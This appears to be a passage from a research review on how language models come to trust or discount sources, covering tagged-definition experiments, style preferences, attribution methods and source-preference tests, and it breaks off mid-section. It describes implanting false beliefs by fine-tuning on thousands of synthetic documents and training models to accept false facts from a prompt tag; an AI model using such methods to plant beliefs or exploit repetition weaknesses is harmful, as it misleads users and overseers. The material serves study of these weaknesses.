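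The alignment result explains less than it seems to. According to the formula, better alignment is nearly the same thing as the effect itself, which is that a training step on the definition helps more with the question. The result places the difference in the learning step but doesn't explain why the first stage produced it, as the researchers acknowledge.

According to the *selective retrieval* explanation, the difference arises when the model answers. On this explanation, the model stores definitions in slightly different places depending on their tags and learns to retrieve from the places that proved useful. New definitions with the reliable tag are stored in places the model already retrieves from.

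To test this, the researchers used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. They gave the model a question about an alias and trained the probe to identify which tag had introduced it. With the standard word order, the probe did no better than guessing and couldn't even detect whether the alias had a definition. With the alias before the tag, it succeeded. Since the effect occurs in both orders, the model probably doesn't need to recall a claim's source to discount it. The failed probe is only moderate evidence, because the information might be present in a form that a linear probe can't read. The researchers also don't rule out a weaker version of the idea, in which the model looks only where reliable definitions are stored and otherwise retrieves noise.

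If the probe result is correct, a model can discount a claim without retaining any information about why. The students in Hovland and Weiss's study, by contrast, seem to have stopped discounting claims once they lost track of the source.

Another, looser reading is that the tags come to mean something like "is" and "is not". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a related account, in which the model infers how reliable each source must be to explain the training data. Both describe the outcome well, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues doubt that anyone could have predicted it from the first reading. When they skipped the first stage and used the actual words "is" and "is not" as tags, the model absorbed the "is" statements better when tested on giving names, but not when tested on questions about the person's life.

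### Outlets that earn a record by agreement

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with names that look like real outlets. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots, such as one that replies in German. "TechNews" and "BusinessNews" described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included an unsourced description that agreed with one of the outlets. An outlet's reliability was the share of these descriptions that agreed with it.

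The test covered the other 20 chatbots, for which the model had only the two conflicting reports.

| Unsourced text agreeing with TechNews | Model gives TechNews's description |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

A reader who must pick one answer does best by picking the better source every time, so it isn't overconfident to follow a source 92% of the time when it is right 75% of the time. The last row is harder to explain, because there was no reason to prefer either outlet. Perhaps a technology outlet already sounded like the better authority on chatbots, though with 20 test cases and five repeats, the preference could be a quirk of the setup.

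The model only had to say what each chatbot does. Berglund and colleagues also asked it to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable outlet had described, but those early results were inconclusive.

TechNews's record of reliability came only from its agreement with other text. Nothing in the data marked a description as true, so a model can evidently rank sources without access to the truth. This ability is useful if most text is accurate but risky otherwise.

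### Conflicting biographies in different styles

Models also have preferences before fine-tuning begins. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested for them with 1,000 invented people. Each person had two incompatible sets of facts, covering birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer, and each set appeared in only one style. Olivia Hamilton, for instance, was born in Nanjing in 2012 according to a newspaper-style biography and in Paris in 1803 according to a novelistic one.

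GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, helped write 50 templates per style. Each set of facts appeared in five of them, so neither version had more repetition behind it. After fine-tuning Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on both, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to short, plain statements of the rival facts:

preference score for style A over style B = test pairs in which A's fact gets the higher probability ÷ all test pairs

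A score of 50% means no preference. The score measures how often one version wins, regardless of the margin, so a 63.9% preference doesn't mean the model gives the newspaper's version a 63.9% probability.

| Preferred style over the other | All five facts | Birth date | Mean of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 63.9% | 80.1% | 59.9% |
| Scientific report over novel | 61.8% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
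| Newspaper over social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 56.5% |
| Correct over poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 55.7% |
| Scientific report over social media | 59.1% | 76.0% | 55.0% |

The model favoured newspapers and scientific reports equally, and did the same with social media and novels. It therefore favours formal writing and correct spelling, but much of the average preference comes from birth dates. For employers, it favoured newspapers over social media by only 52.5% to 47.5%.

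Li and colleagues repeated the test with statements in a novelistic style and found almost the same average preference for newspapers over novels, 64.8%. They conclude that the style of the test makes no significant difference. But the score for birth dates fell from 80.1% to 57.0%, while the score for majors rose from 63.7% to 83.5%. The overall preference for newspapers looks reliable, but its size for any one kind of fact seems to depend on the wording.

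Other models showed the same preferences. The preference for newspapers over social media was 77.3% in Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters and about 57% to 60% in two Chinese models tested in Chinese. In the Pythia family, it grew with model size.

It's tempting to call this trust, but there is a duller explanation. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on one style at a time, with no conflict at all, the models learned newspaper and scientific prose faster. A birth date may be easier to extract from a plain opening sentence than from "Once upon a time, specifically on October 22, 1803", and misspelled words are harder to predict. The formal version could win because the model learned it better, without any judgment about its credibility. (How style affects a model that reads a document in its prompt is a separate matter.)

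### Agreement with the majority

Li and colleagues propose that preferences of this kind come from consistency. They hypothesize that a model detects which features of a text tend to accompany agreement with the rest of the training data, then learns more from texts with those features. For example, newspapers mostly agree with other pages about where someone was born, but novels may not.

To test this, the researchers attached invented newspaper names to biographies and controlled how much other text agreed with each group of newspapers. For example, if newspapers in group A gave a person's birthplace as Tokyo and newspapers in group B gave it as Toronto, the researchers added biographies with no source, some giving Tokyo and some Toronto. They did this for one set of people, then measured the preference score on a second set, for whom the model saw only one biography from each group.

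When each group had five supporting biographies, the score stayed close to 50%. As group A's share of the supporting biographies grew, the model increasingly preferred A's claims about the second set of people, even though those biographies gave no evidence about them. The model also learned a rule based on the issue number of a single publication, with issues below 1,000 in one group and those above in the other. The preference built up over about ten passes through the data.

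The researchers then applied the method to the preference for newspapers over novels. The preference disappeared when the supporting biographies supported the two styles equally, and it reversed when they supported the novels over the newspapers 9 to 1.

This counts against the explanation that the model favored newspaper prose only because it is easier to learn from, but doesn't rule it out. If that were the only reason, evidence about other people shouldn't have reversed the preference. But the experiment only shows that consistency can create or undo a preference during fine-tuning, not that it created the original one during pretraining. Li and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that the right experiment, pretraining on carefully selected data, was too expensive.

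Consistency can also differ widely from truth, as *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) shows. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error, and without source cues. The score was the probability of the correct solution divided by the total probability of the correct solution and every error that the generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

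With random errors, the largest model in the main test, at 86 million parameters, scored 59.0%, while smaller models showed no preference for the correct solutions. When the errors instead followed one false rule throughout, no model favoured the correct solutions, and scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the scores falling below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. Correct solutions were slightly preferred over a false rule of a different design, scoring 55.6%. Consistency therefore doesn't protect every error, but training mostly failed to filter out consistent ones.

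The result comes from small models on a narrow subject, but it exposes a weakness in the consistency hypothesis. Sites that repeat one coherent falsehood are as consistent with each other as any group of accurate sites. If a model learns to trust sources that agree with each other, it could come to trust these sites to some extent.

### Documents that carry a warning

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that a model often doesn't discount a text that says outright that it is false, even though models can learn to discount a bad tag. They implant false claims by fine-tuning a model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a claim as true. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. After this training, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters repeats most such claims and uses them in other tasks, for instance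 when writing software for an oven.

The researchers then put a disclaimer at the top of every document. A short version described the document as synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer one listed the parts that were untrue. In another test, the researchers labeled the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The disclaimers weakened the models' belief in blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on their belief in more plausible ones. When asked whether such documents were trustworthy, a model easily identified the disclaimers.

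Slocum and colleagues did find one change that worked. They trained a model on conversations that opened with an instruction to pretend that the false claims were true, and the model didn't believe the claims when tested without the instruction. Putting the same kind of instruction above ordinary documents helped only partly. They suspect that the model learns the claims as part of a role, without changing its normal beliefs. That is plausible, but these tests don't look inside the model to check it.

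A meaningless random tag made a difference in one experiment, while the word "false" mostly didn't in the disclaimer experiment. These results are compatible if a cue gets its influence from its record in training. The unreliable tag had appeared above hundreds of definitions that made other texts harder to predict, but in the disclaimer experiment the model was never penalised in training for using a labelled claim. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' trial with "is not" is consistent with this, since the words alone had only a patchy effect. Recognising a warning and learning less from the text below it seem to be separate abilities.

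In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model to believe claims placed in a "facts" tag. They fine-tuned Qwen3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on documents about thousands of invented facts. Each document appeared below a tag containing the claim it took for granted. They also included some true facts so that the model wouldn't learn to associate the tag with falsehood. Then they put new false facts in the tag and asked the model about them.

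Their measure counts an answer only if it uses the fact without citing the prompt as its source. The model scored 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Part of the increase comes from the model no longer mentioning the tag, since the original model often went along with a fact but said where it came from. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the model gave up the belief more easily when challenged than it gave up one implanted by thousands of documents. The results show that trust in a marker can extend to claims the model has never seen, and that it extends further when the training examples are more varied. This differs from implicit meta-learning because the new fact appears only in the prompt and is never stored in the parameters.

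### From small experiments to the web

Pretraining differs greatly from these experiments. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used two tags and made 20 passes over the first-stage data. The web has millions of sites, many of which appear in a dataset only a few times, and text extraction usually removes the address, so a model can't learn separately how reliable each one is.

A model might not have to learn how reliable each source is separately if reliable sources resemble one another. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models group writers by shared features, such as formality, and learn how truthful each group is. They tested this by training small models from scratch on arithmetic, with a symbol for the writer in front of each equation. Every operation had a right and a wrong interpretation. In one version of the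 data, two writers were nearly always right and two were nearly always wrong. In the other, each writer was right about different operations, so there was no truthful group.

When there was a group of truthful writers, the models could infer from a new writer's good record on some operations that the writer would also be right on operations where they had never seen that writer. Without such a group, they couldn't do this reliably. Models could likewise come to trust an unfamiliar website because it resembles sites they already trust. That trust might be misplaced, since Gururangan and colleagues' quality filter couldn't distinguish reliable news outlets from unreliable ones by their prose.

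*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler way for a model to learn which text to believe. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model predicts the next one better if it keeps track of whether the text has been accurate so far. The paper's one-layer model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false. A model could therefore discount an unreliable page because of its errors, without any cue to its source such as its address or style.

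Slocum and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether pretraining teaches a large model to learn much more from respected institutions, and their results suggest it doesn't. They rewrote their 40,000 documents so that the people and institutions in them were real and well known, fictional but believable, or absent. None of these changes affected how firmly the model believed the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday words did lower belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

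This result is not conclusive, because the comparison used 40,000 documents, all in agreement, while belief in a claim typically appeared somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000. That much text may have been enough to produce belief whatever the source. The drop from plain language shows that belief wasn't at its maximum on every test, so this can't be the whole explanation, but a comparison at 2,000 documents would have been more likely to reveal any effect of the names.

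Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw something similar in their number puzzles. When they added more training questions about each alias, the model became nearly perfect at answering new ones, and the reliable definitions no longer made a difference because the model could work out the same information from the questions. On the web, learned trust would therefore matter most for claims that appear on only a handful of pages, where the model has little other evidence.

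## Tracing trust back to training documents

The experiments with tags and invented outlets show that training can teach a model to prefer one source, but they don't identify which pages gave an existing model its preferences. *Data attribution* methods estimate which training documents caused a given output, starting from how the output would differ if the model had never seen a particular document.

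The direct way to test whether a document shaped what a model trusts is to retrain the model from scratch without it and compare the two models. Suppose a model recommends the Northvale Institute's sleeping tablet, and someone suspects that the institute's bulletin is the reason. If a model trained without the bulletin still recommends the tablet, the bulletin wasn't necessary for the recommendation. Researchers treat this *leave-one-out* test as the reference for other methods because it changes the suspected cause and observes the effect.

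The test is also impractical at scale, because each document needs its own training run and a pretraining set can contain hundreds of millions of documents. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) report in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, that even approximate versions of the test take hundreds of runs. Two runs on the same data also differ by chance, so a small effect is hard to distinguish from noise without repeated runs.

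### The influence function

An *influence function* estimates the result of the leave-one-out test from a single trained model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula in this form:

influence of a document on an answer = ∇L(answer)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(document)

L is the loss. Its gradient on the document, ∇L(document), shows how training on the document would change each parameter, and ∇L(answer) shows how sensitive the answer is to each parameter. Without the middle term, the formula is the dot product from the gradient alignment hypothesis.

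The middle term accounts for the rest of the training data. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters move. In directions where the loss curves sharply, the other documents constrain the parameters strongly, so removing one document changes little. Multiplying by the inverse of H therefore shrinks the influence in those directions and enlarges it in directions where the other documents constrain the parameters weakly.

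If a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, and the gradients for the document and the answer both equal 1 in each parameter, the plain dot product is 1 + 1 = 2, with equal shares from the two parameters. Weighting by the inverse Hessian gives 1/10 + 1/0.1 = 10.1, nearly all of it from the second parameter. A positive score means that removing the document would make the answer less probable.

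The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which neural networks usually don't reach. Sindlinger and colleagues add that the standard corrections for this problem shift the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect. The leave-one-out effect can also be the wrong thing to measure. If a thousand pages make the same claim, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though removing all of them would. A publisher's influence also comes from many pages together, and adding up their separate scores may not give the right total.

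H is also too large to use directly. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it has 64 quintillion entries, so every practical method approximates it.

### Stating a fact and moving the model

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied such an approximation to a whole pretraining set. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each document's gradient to 65,536 numbers and scales it to length one, so that long documents don't dominate. The compressed gradients for 365 million passages still took up 87 terabytes.

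The researchers traced 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located, in a model with 8 billion parameters. For each fact, they checked whether any of the ten top-ranked passages stated it. They also gave the trained model one more training step on each passage and measured how much more probable the right answer became. This second test is a substitute for retraining the model, which would take much more compute.

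| Method of ranking passages | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words (BM25, a standard search formula) | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Matching meaning (a text-embedding model) | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

The passages that most influenced the model often did not state the fact. The same pattern held in a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, where sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points and those TrackStar selected raised it by 0.90.

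Many of the influential passages seem to support a good guess. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the most influential passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may be inferring a likely place from the name. A passage saying that a man was born in Amsterdam supported the answer that his native language was Dutch. Other results look like noise, such as a comics podcast as the top passage for Cadillac's founding in Detroit.

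The extra training step somewhat favors gradient methods, since they are designed to predict the effect of a small step. That advantage can't explain all the results, because the plain dot product of gradients did very badly, with a rise of 0.04 points. A more serious limitation is that the test shows what a passage would teach the finished model, which may differ from what it taught during training. Chang and colleagues suspect that facts learned early leave only weak gradients at the end, so the pages that first taught those facts could score low.

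The gap between the documents that state a fact and those that influence the model's answer narrowed as models grew and trained on more text. It was still present at 8 billion parameters, but might be smaller in today's largest models.

### Checks by retraining

Retraining becomes feasible with small models or small fine-tuning sets. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 5,500 short facts, some of them false in a consistent way. One set of examples replaced Italy with Canada, including a statement that the cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada. The model then answered that Pietro Ferrero, who died in Italy, had died in Canada. The task was to find the examples responsible for such errors, and they designed it so that looking for words shared by the examples and the answer would help little.

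Ranking by gradient similarity placed 49% to 63% of the relevant examples in the top 50, depending on the model, compared with 24% to 31% for word matching. On an older benchmark, where questions and supporting sentences shared much of their wording, word matching scored 78% to 87% and gradient similarity scored 13% to 26%.

Jiao and colleagues then deleted the ten top-ranked examples for each entity, retrained, and repeated the questions, which they had chosen because the original model answered them falsely every time. The 8-billion-parameter model still gave the false answer 27% of the time when word matching was used to rank the examples, compared with 1% for gradient similarity. The gap was much smaller in a 1-billion-parameter model, at 18% and 13% respectively. The comparison lacks a run with ten random deletions, so some of the drop from 100% may come from retraining alone.

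Retraining on the older benchmark gave an odder result. In the same 8-billion-parameter model, one gradient method, LESS, placed only 3.6% of the supporting sentences in its top 50, while word matching placed 86.6%. Yet the model answered correctly less often when retrained without LESS's top ten examples (29%) than without word matching's (39%). As with Chang and colleagues' extra training step, the examples that affected the model's answers most weren't necessarily the ones a person would cite.

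Sindlinger and colleagues ran a stricter check on small models trained from scratch. For facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they removed every Wikipedia sentence that contained both names. If one of the names was uncommon, they also removed the sentences that contained it alone. They then trained a second model on the remaining text. Accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. The second model missed 261 facts that the first had learned, but it also got some facts right that the first had missed.

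The removed sentences evidently mattered for those 261 facts, so a good method should find them. Among the ten sentences that one leading method ranked highest, 19% on average named both halves of the fact and 66% named only one. Some of the sentences that named only one half had also been removed, so not all of them are mistakes. The methods did better on grammar. For one type of sentence beginning "There are", up to 86% of the top-ranked examples were of the right type.

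About a fifth of the top-ranked sentences for facts were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling gradients to unit length, which gives a single name great weight in a very short text. The Buenos Aires fragment looks just like a dateline, so a study of provenance artifacts could find that datelines are highly influential when their scores only reflect how short the text is.

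### Separating support from resemblance

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested whether search methods could find the training article behind a model's answer when resemblance was not a reliable clue. They further trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and asked the models questions about them. The candidate articles included "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject, style and much of its wording but omit or change the facts needed for the answer. The best of eleven search methods put a correct article in its top ten for 37.3% of answers. A ranking model trained with anti-documents as incorrect matches raised this to 52.2%, but its rate on indirectly worded questions was only 17.7%.

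This benchmark is a good test of whether a document supports an answer, but not of whether the document caused it. Two newspapers may support an answer equally well even if the model learned it from only one of them. Li and colleagues warn against reading a high rank as a definitive causal claim.

Style can mislead attribution too. Jiao and colleagues tested how well attribution methods found unsafe examples in a fine-tuning set, then added safe examples in a similar style, such as polite refusals of harmful requests. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the detection score of LESS, a gradient method, fell from 0.63 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect. A classifier applied directly to the examples scored 0.83 before the change and 0.82 after it. If gradient methods confuse a refusal with the harmful reply it resembles, they could also credit a newspaper for an answer that only sounds like newspaper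 prose.

How documents rank also depends on the attribution method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods from four families, based on gradients, internal activations, text embeddings and word overlap. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between word overlap and embeddings. They caution that someone could pick whichever method gives the answer they want, which would be easy in a dispute over which publisher shaped a model.

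Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in their position paper, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, that a document's source, structure and wording can all affect the same influence score. They describe an attempt by Coalson and colleagues to reduce toxic output by dropping the tenth of documents with the most influence on it. Toxicity fell by at most 10%, because the scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and stray words in harmless text. Scoring individual words and suppressing the worst clusters cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten. The same approach might separate the influence of a page's byline from that of its claims.

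### Influence by source

Trust in a source is how much more a claim influences the model when that source makes it than when another source makes the same claim. Ranking real documents by influence can't isolate this difference, because real sources also differ in subject, wording and how often they repeat a claim.

No published study appears to compare documents' influence on a model's beliefs by the quality of their source, or to remove one class of publisher, retrain the model, and test which of two conflicting claims it accepts. The nearest work compares documents by subject. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measured how far each example moved a model towards its final parameters. Literary text ranked higher early in training, and science and technology ranked higher later. They also describe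 earlier work by Wang and colleagues in which papers from the arXiv repository and code from GitHub were unusually valuable for predicting mathematical text. arXiv and GitHub are sources of a kind, but they also contain much of the mathematics, so this result may reflect subject rather than source.

*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) traced how Wikipedia volunteers influence language models by adding material on animal welfare to articles about restaurants, supermarkets and politicians. The study paired 36 of these sections with others from the same articles. The volunteers' sections made up 68% of the five most influential sections for questions about animal welfare, and 52% for other questions about the same companies, where chance is 50%. So text about animal welfare influences predictions about animal welfare, but the study can't show whether the Wikipedia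 name adds to that influence, because every section came from Wikipedia. Testing that would require the same text under another name.

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, document models' preferences for particular news outlets but say they did not determine the causes. They tested one simple explanation by counting how often each outlet's name appears with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten pretraining datasets. The counts didn't explain the models' rankings. Fox News had high counts but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but ranked high. Because these counts don't distinguish praise from criticism, what other pages say about an outlet could still affect how models rank it.

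Pretraining may not be the only cause of a model's preferences. Khan and colleagues found markedly different preferences in two models that different developers had fine-tuned from the same base model. Tracing a preference only to web pages could therefore miss part of its origin.

Learned trust is also hard to trace with influence functions. In the tag experiments, the first-stage definitions never mentioned the people introduced later, so they affected answers about those people only by changing how the model learned. An influence function works from the final parameters and does not account for the order of training, so it would probably assign those earlier texts little influence. MAGIC, which traces training backwards step by step, could in principle detect the effect, but it is demanding to run, and Brazilek and colleagues used it on a fine-tuning set of 236 documents.

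### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would add the same articles to the pretraining data of two models, but swap their marks of origin. Researchers would write pairs of articles about invented things, identical except for one incompatible claim, for instance that a bridge opened in 1962 or in 1971. For the first model, one article in each pair would carry the name, dateline and byline of a real outlet with a good record, and the other those of a real outlet with a poor one. The second model would receive the articles in the same order with these marks exchanged.

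After training, the researchers would ask both models when the bridge opened, without naming a source. For each model they would calculate m = log(probability of 1962 ÷ probability of 1971). If the reliable outlet gives 1962 in the first model and 1971 in the second, then:

source effect = (m₁ − m₂) ÷ 2

content effect = (m₁ + m₂) ÷ 2

If m₁ is 0.9 and m₂ is 0.1, the source effect is 0.4, so the reliable outlet's artifacts multiply the odds of its claim by about 1.5. The content effect of 0.5 reflects the models' general leaning towards 1962, which the swap keeps out of the source effect. The researchers would also ask the models what each outlet had reported. If the models recall both reports equally well but favour one when no source is named, they don't favour it just because they learned that article better.

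The number of copies should vary from one to several thousand, because Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents that all agreed when they found that famous names made no difference. Including invented outlets with no track record would show how much a respectable-sounding name matters by itself. Testing the models before and after fine-tuning would separate its effect from that of earlier training.

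Training another model from scratch without either outlet's own pages would help identify the cause. If the preference shrinks, the model probably learned it from what the outlets published. If it survives, it more likely came from what other pages say about them. Removing an outlet requires a full pretraining run, so this test would take more compute than the swap, which could start from a partly trained model such as one of the 154 public checkpoints of a Pythia model.

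Finally, the researchers would calculate each inserted article's influence on its own claim and check a sample by retraining without those articles. Comparing influence with belief gives four possible results:

| Belief favours the reliable outlet's claim | Influence is higher with the reliable outlet's artifacts | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model has learned to trust the outlet, and attribution can detect it |
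| Yes | No | The model has learned to trust the outlet, but the attribution method misses it |
| No | Yes | The score responds to the artifacts' wording or length |
| No | No | No sign of learned trust at that number of copies |

Only the first result would justify using influence scores to study trust in ordinary web pages, where nobody can swap the artifacts and retrain the model.

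## When two named sources disagree

Researchers can test how a trained model treats sources without tracing how it learned to do so. They show the model a *knowledge conflict*, where two texts, or a text and the model's memory, give incompatible answers. They label each text with a source's name. The model's *source preference* is how its choice between the answers changes when the names are added.

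### Invented sources and plain tables

Schuster and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled test. They gave 13 open-weight models 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, buildings, products and other things. The models came from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The tables in each pair agreed on everything except one fact, such as a person's date of birth, which was altered in one table to another plausible value. When the tables had no sources, the models chose the altered value about half the time.

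The researchers invented the sources too. Government agencies had names like "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", and newspapers combined typical American titles with fictional place names. Individuals were social media users, such as @GrantedMortal7505, or people with common American names. An invented newspaper has no political reputation or famous scandals, so a preference for it has to come from what the model associates with newspapers in general.

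The model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each letter:

P(A) = probability of "A" ÷ (probability of "A" + probability of "B")

source preference = P(A) with sources − P(A) without sources

Here is an example with invented probabilities. Table A, from the registry, lists Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986, and table B, from a social media user, lists it as 14 August 1987. Without sources, the model assigns "A" a probability of 0.54 and "B" 0.36, so P(A) = 0.54 ÷ 0.90 = 0.60. With sources, the probabilities are 0.72 and 0.18, so P(A) = 0.72 ÷ 0.90 = 0.80. The preference for the registry is the difference between the two values of P(A), which is 20 percentage points.

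The final score averages both orders of the tables. If the registry's date goes from 0.40 to 0.56 when its table comes second, the preference in that order is 16 points, and the average is 18. Models that chose more by position tended to show weaker source preferences (a correlation of −0.4), so Schuster and colleagues think their scores are conservative.

### Institutions above individuals

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, government came first in the combined ranking, newspapers second and individuals last. Eleven of the models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The combined ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed the answer labels, reworded the instructions or made the sources less prominent.

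The ranking also didn't depend on forcing the models to choose. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", 11 models produced the same ranking. Eight of the 13 gave that option a probability below 10% even when neither table had a source and nothing in the tables could settle the question.

The ranking doesn't show how strong each preference is. In the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a government source gained 29.6 points against a table with no source but only 3.4 points against a social media user. The lead for government may also partly reflect expertise. The researchers matched agencies to the subject, so a civil registry reported on people, but they used general newspapers. The experiment doesn't separate a general preference for government from a preference for the natural authority on a fact, such as a civil registry on a birth date.

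All the models also tended to favour more popular sources, choosing newspapers with a circulation of 25,000 to 600,000 over those with 100 to 5,000, and social media users with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100. To check that the models weren't just responding to large numbers, the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an "Article ID", and the preference disappeared.

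Demographic details had only weak effects. Most models were slightly more likely to choose claims from women, older people, people with academic titles, and newspapers from the same place as the subject.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without showing them a conflict. They compared the answers with the models' actual choices in 195 cases, 15 pairs of source types for each model. In 139 cases the stated preference was for the same source as the actual one but was significantly stronger. In 38 the two preferences were for opposite sources, and both were significant. For instance, the largest Gemma and Llama models favoured younger people's tables but called older people more credible. A model's stated preference is therefore a fair guide to which source it will favour, but it often overstates how strongly.

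### Copies and witnesses

In the repetition test, a government agency gives one answer and social media users give another. The researchers varied how many users supported the second answer and how many times the table containing it appeared. They compared each arrangement with one table from one user.

| Support for the social media answer | Copies of the table | Users | Average change in source preference | Answer the models favour |
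|---|---|---|---|---|
| One table listing two users | 1 | 2 | 6.2 points | Mostly the government's |
| The same user's table twice | 2 | 1 | 30.0 points | The social media answer |
| Two identical tables from different users | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points | The social media answer |

Showing one user's table twice was enough to reverse the preference in every model, although the second copy contained no new information.

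Bayes' rule gives more weight to a second user than to a second copy. Suppose the agency is right 80% of the time and each user 60%. With one user against the agency, the odds on the user's answer are (0.6 ÷ 0.4) ÷ (0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 0.375, a probability of 27%. A second copy from the same user should leave it at 27%. A second user with independent knowledge should multiply the odds by 1.5, which raises the probability to 36%. In the experiment, a second copy added nearly 30 points and a second user about 4 to 6. The models responded far more to the number of tokens supporting an answer than to the number of users who gave it.

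The test may understate how much the number of separate users affects the models, because a second username adds only a few tokens to a table's heading and is easy to overlook. Two users with identical tables may also have copied each other, so a careful reader wouldn't treat them as fully independent either. But neither point explains why a second copy from the same user should count as more evidence.

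When an unsourced table appeared twice, models favored it over a sourced table that appeared once, reversing their usual preference. Repetition had a larger effect when neither table had a source, so the source still had some influence.

This weakness matters for retrieval because a search may return five newspapers' reprints of one news agency's story, and a model that counts tokens could treat them as overwhelming support. Similarly, a statement seems more accurate to people if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

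### Real outlets and their credentials

Khan and colleagues tested twelve models using the names of real news outlets, academic journals and shopping sites, which have reputations that invented names lack. They showed each model two stories with the same meaning under different outlets' names and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. An outlet's score was the share of its pairings it won, so every outlet would score about 50% if names made no difference.

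Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences largely agreed on the ranking. As with the invented sources, models usually gave more extreme answers when asked about the sources directly than when choosing between stories. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, the standard deviation of the political news outlets' scores was 29 points when the model judged the names alone and 18 when it chose between stories.

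The preferences also depended on the subject. When choosing between papers for a seminar, the models picked the one labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the papers were about health, but only 19% of the time if they were about computer vision. The models seem to take some account of what a journal is an authority on, rather than always favouring famous names.

They were less consistent with different forms of the same name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of pairings when it saw the full name, but in only 53% when it saw the handle @apfactcheck. (A publisher's logo in an image is another way to present the same source.)

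When Khan and colleagues replaced the names with credentials, some results were inconsistent. Describing a source as "established in" a given year had a different effect from giving its age in "years old". GPT-4.1 Mini favoured outlets with fewer followers when asked about them directly, but favoured those with more when choosing articles. Only citation scores had a consistent effect, with higher scores always counting in a journal's favour.

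### News articles with swapped names

The same researchers then used real articles, which differ in content as well as source. They took 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that groups news coverage by political leaning. Each event had one article from a left-leaning outlet, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, and the models had to choose which to publish based on journalistic standards. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted with the names, and models often chose a right-leaning outlet's article when it carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name.

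The source evidently outweighed the content in many of these choices. But nobody had established which article in each group was best, so the experiment can't show that the models chose a worse article because of its label.

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, found the same pattern in citations. They also used AllSides, so the two studies share a source of articles and ratings. Five models answered 1,340 questions about events in 2024, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article to cite. The researchers measured the imbalance with this index:

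citation preference = (left citations − right citations) ÷ (left citations + right citations) × 100%

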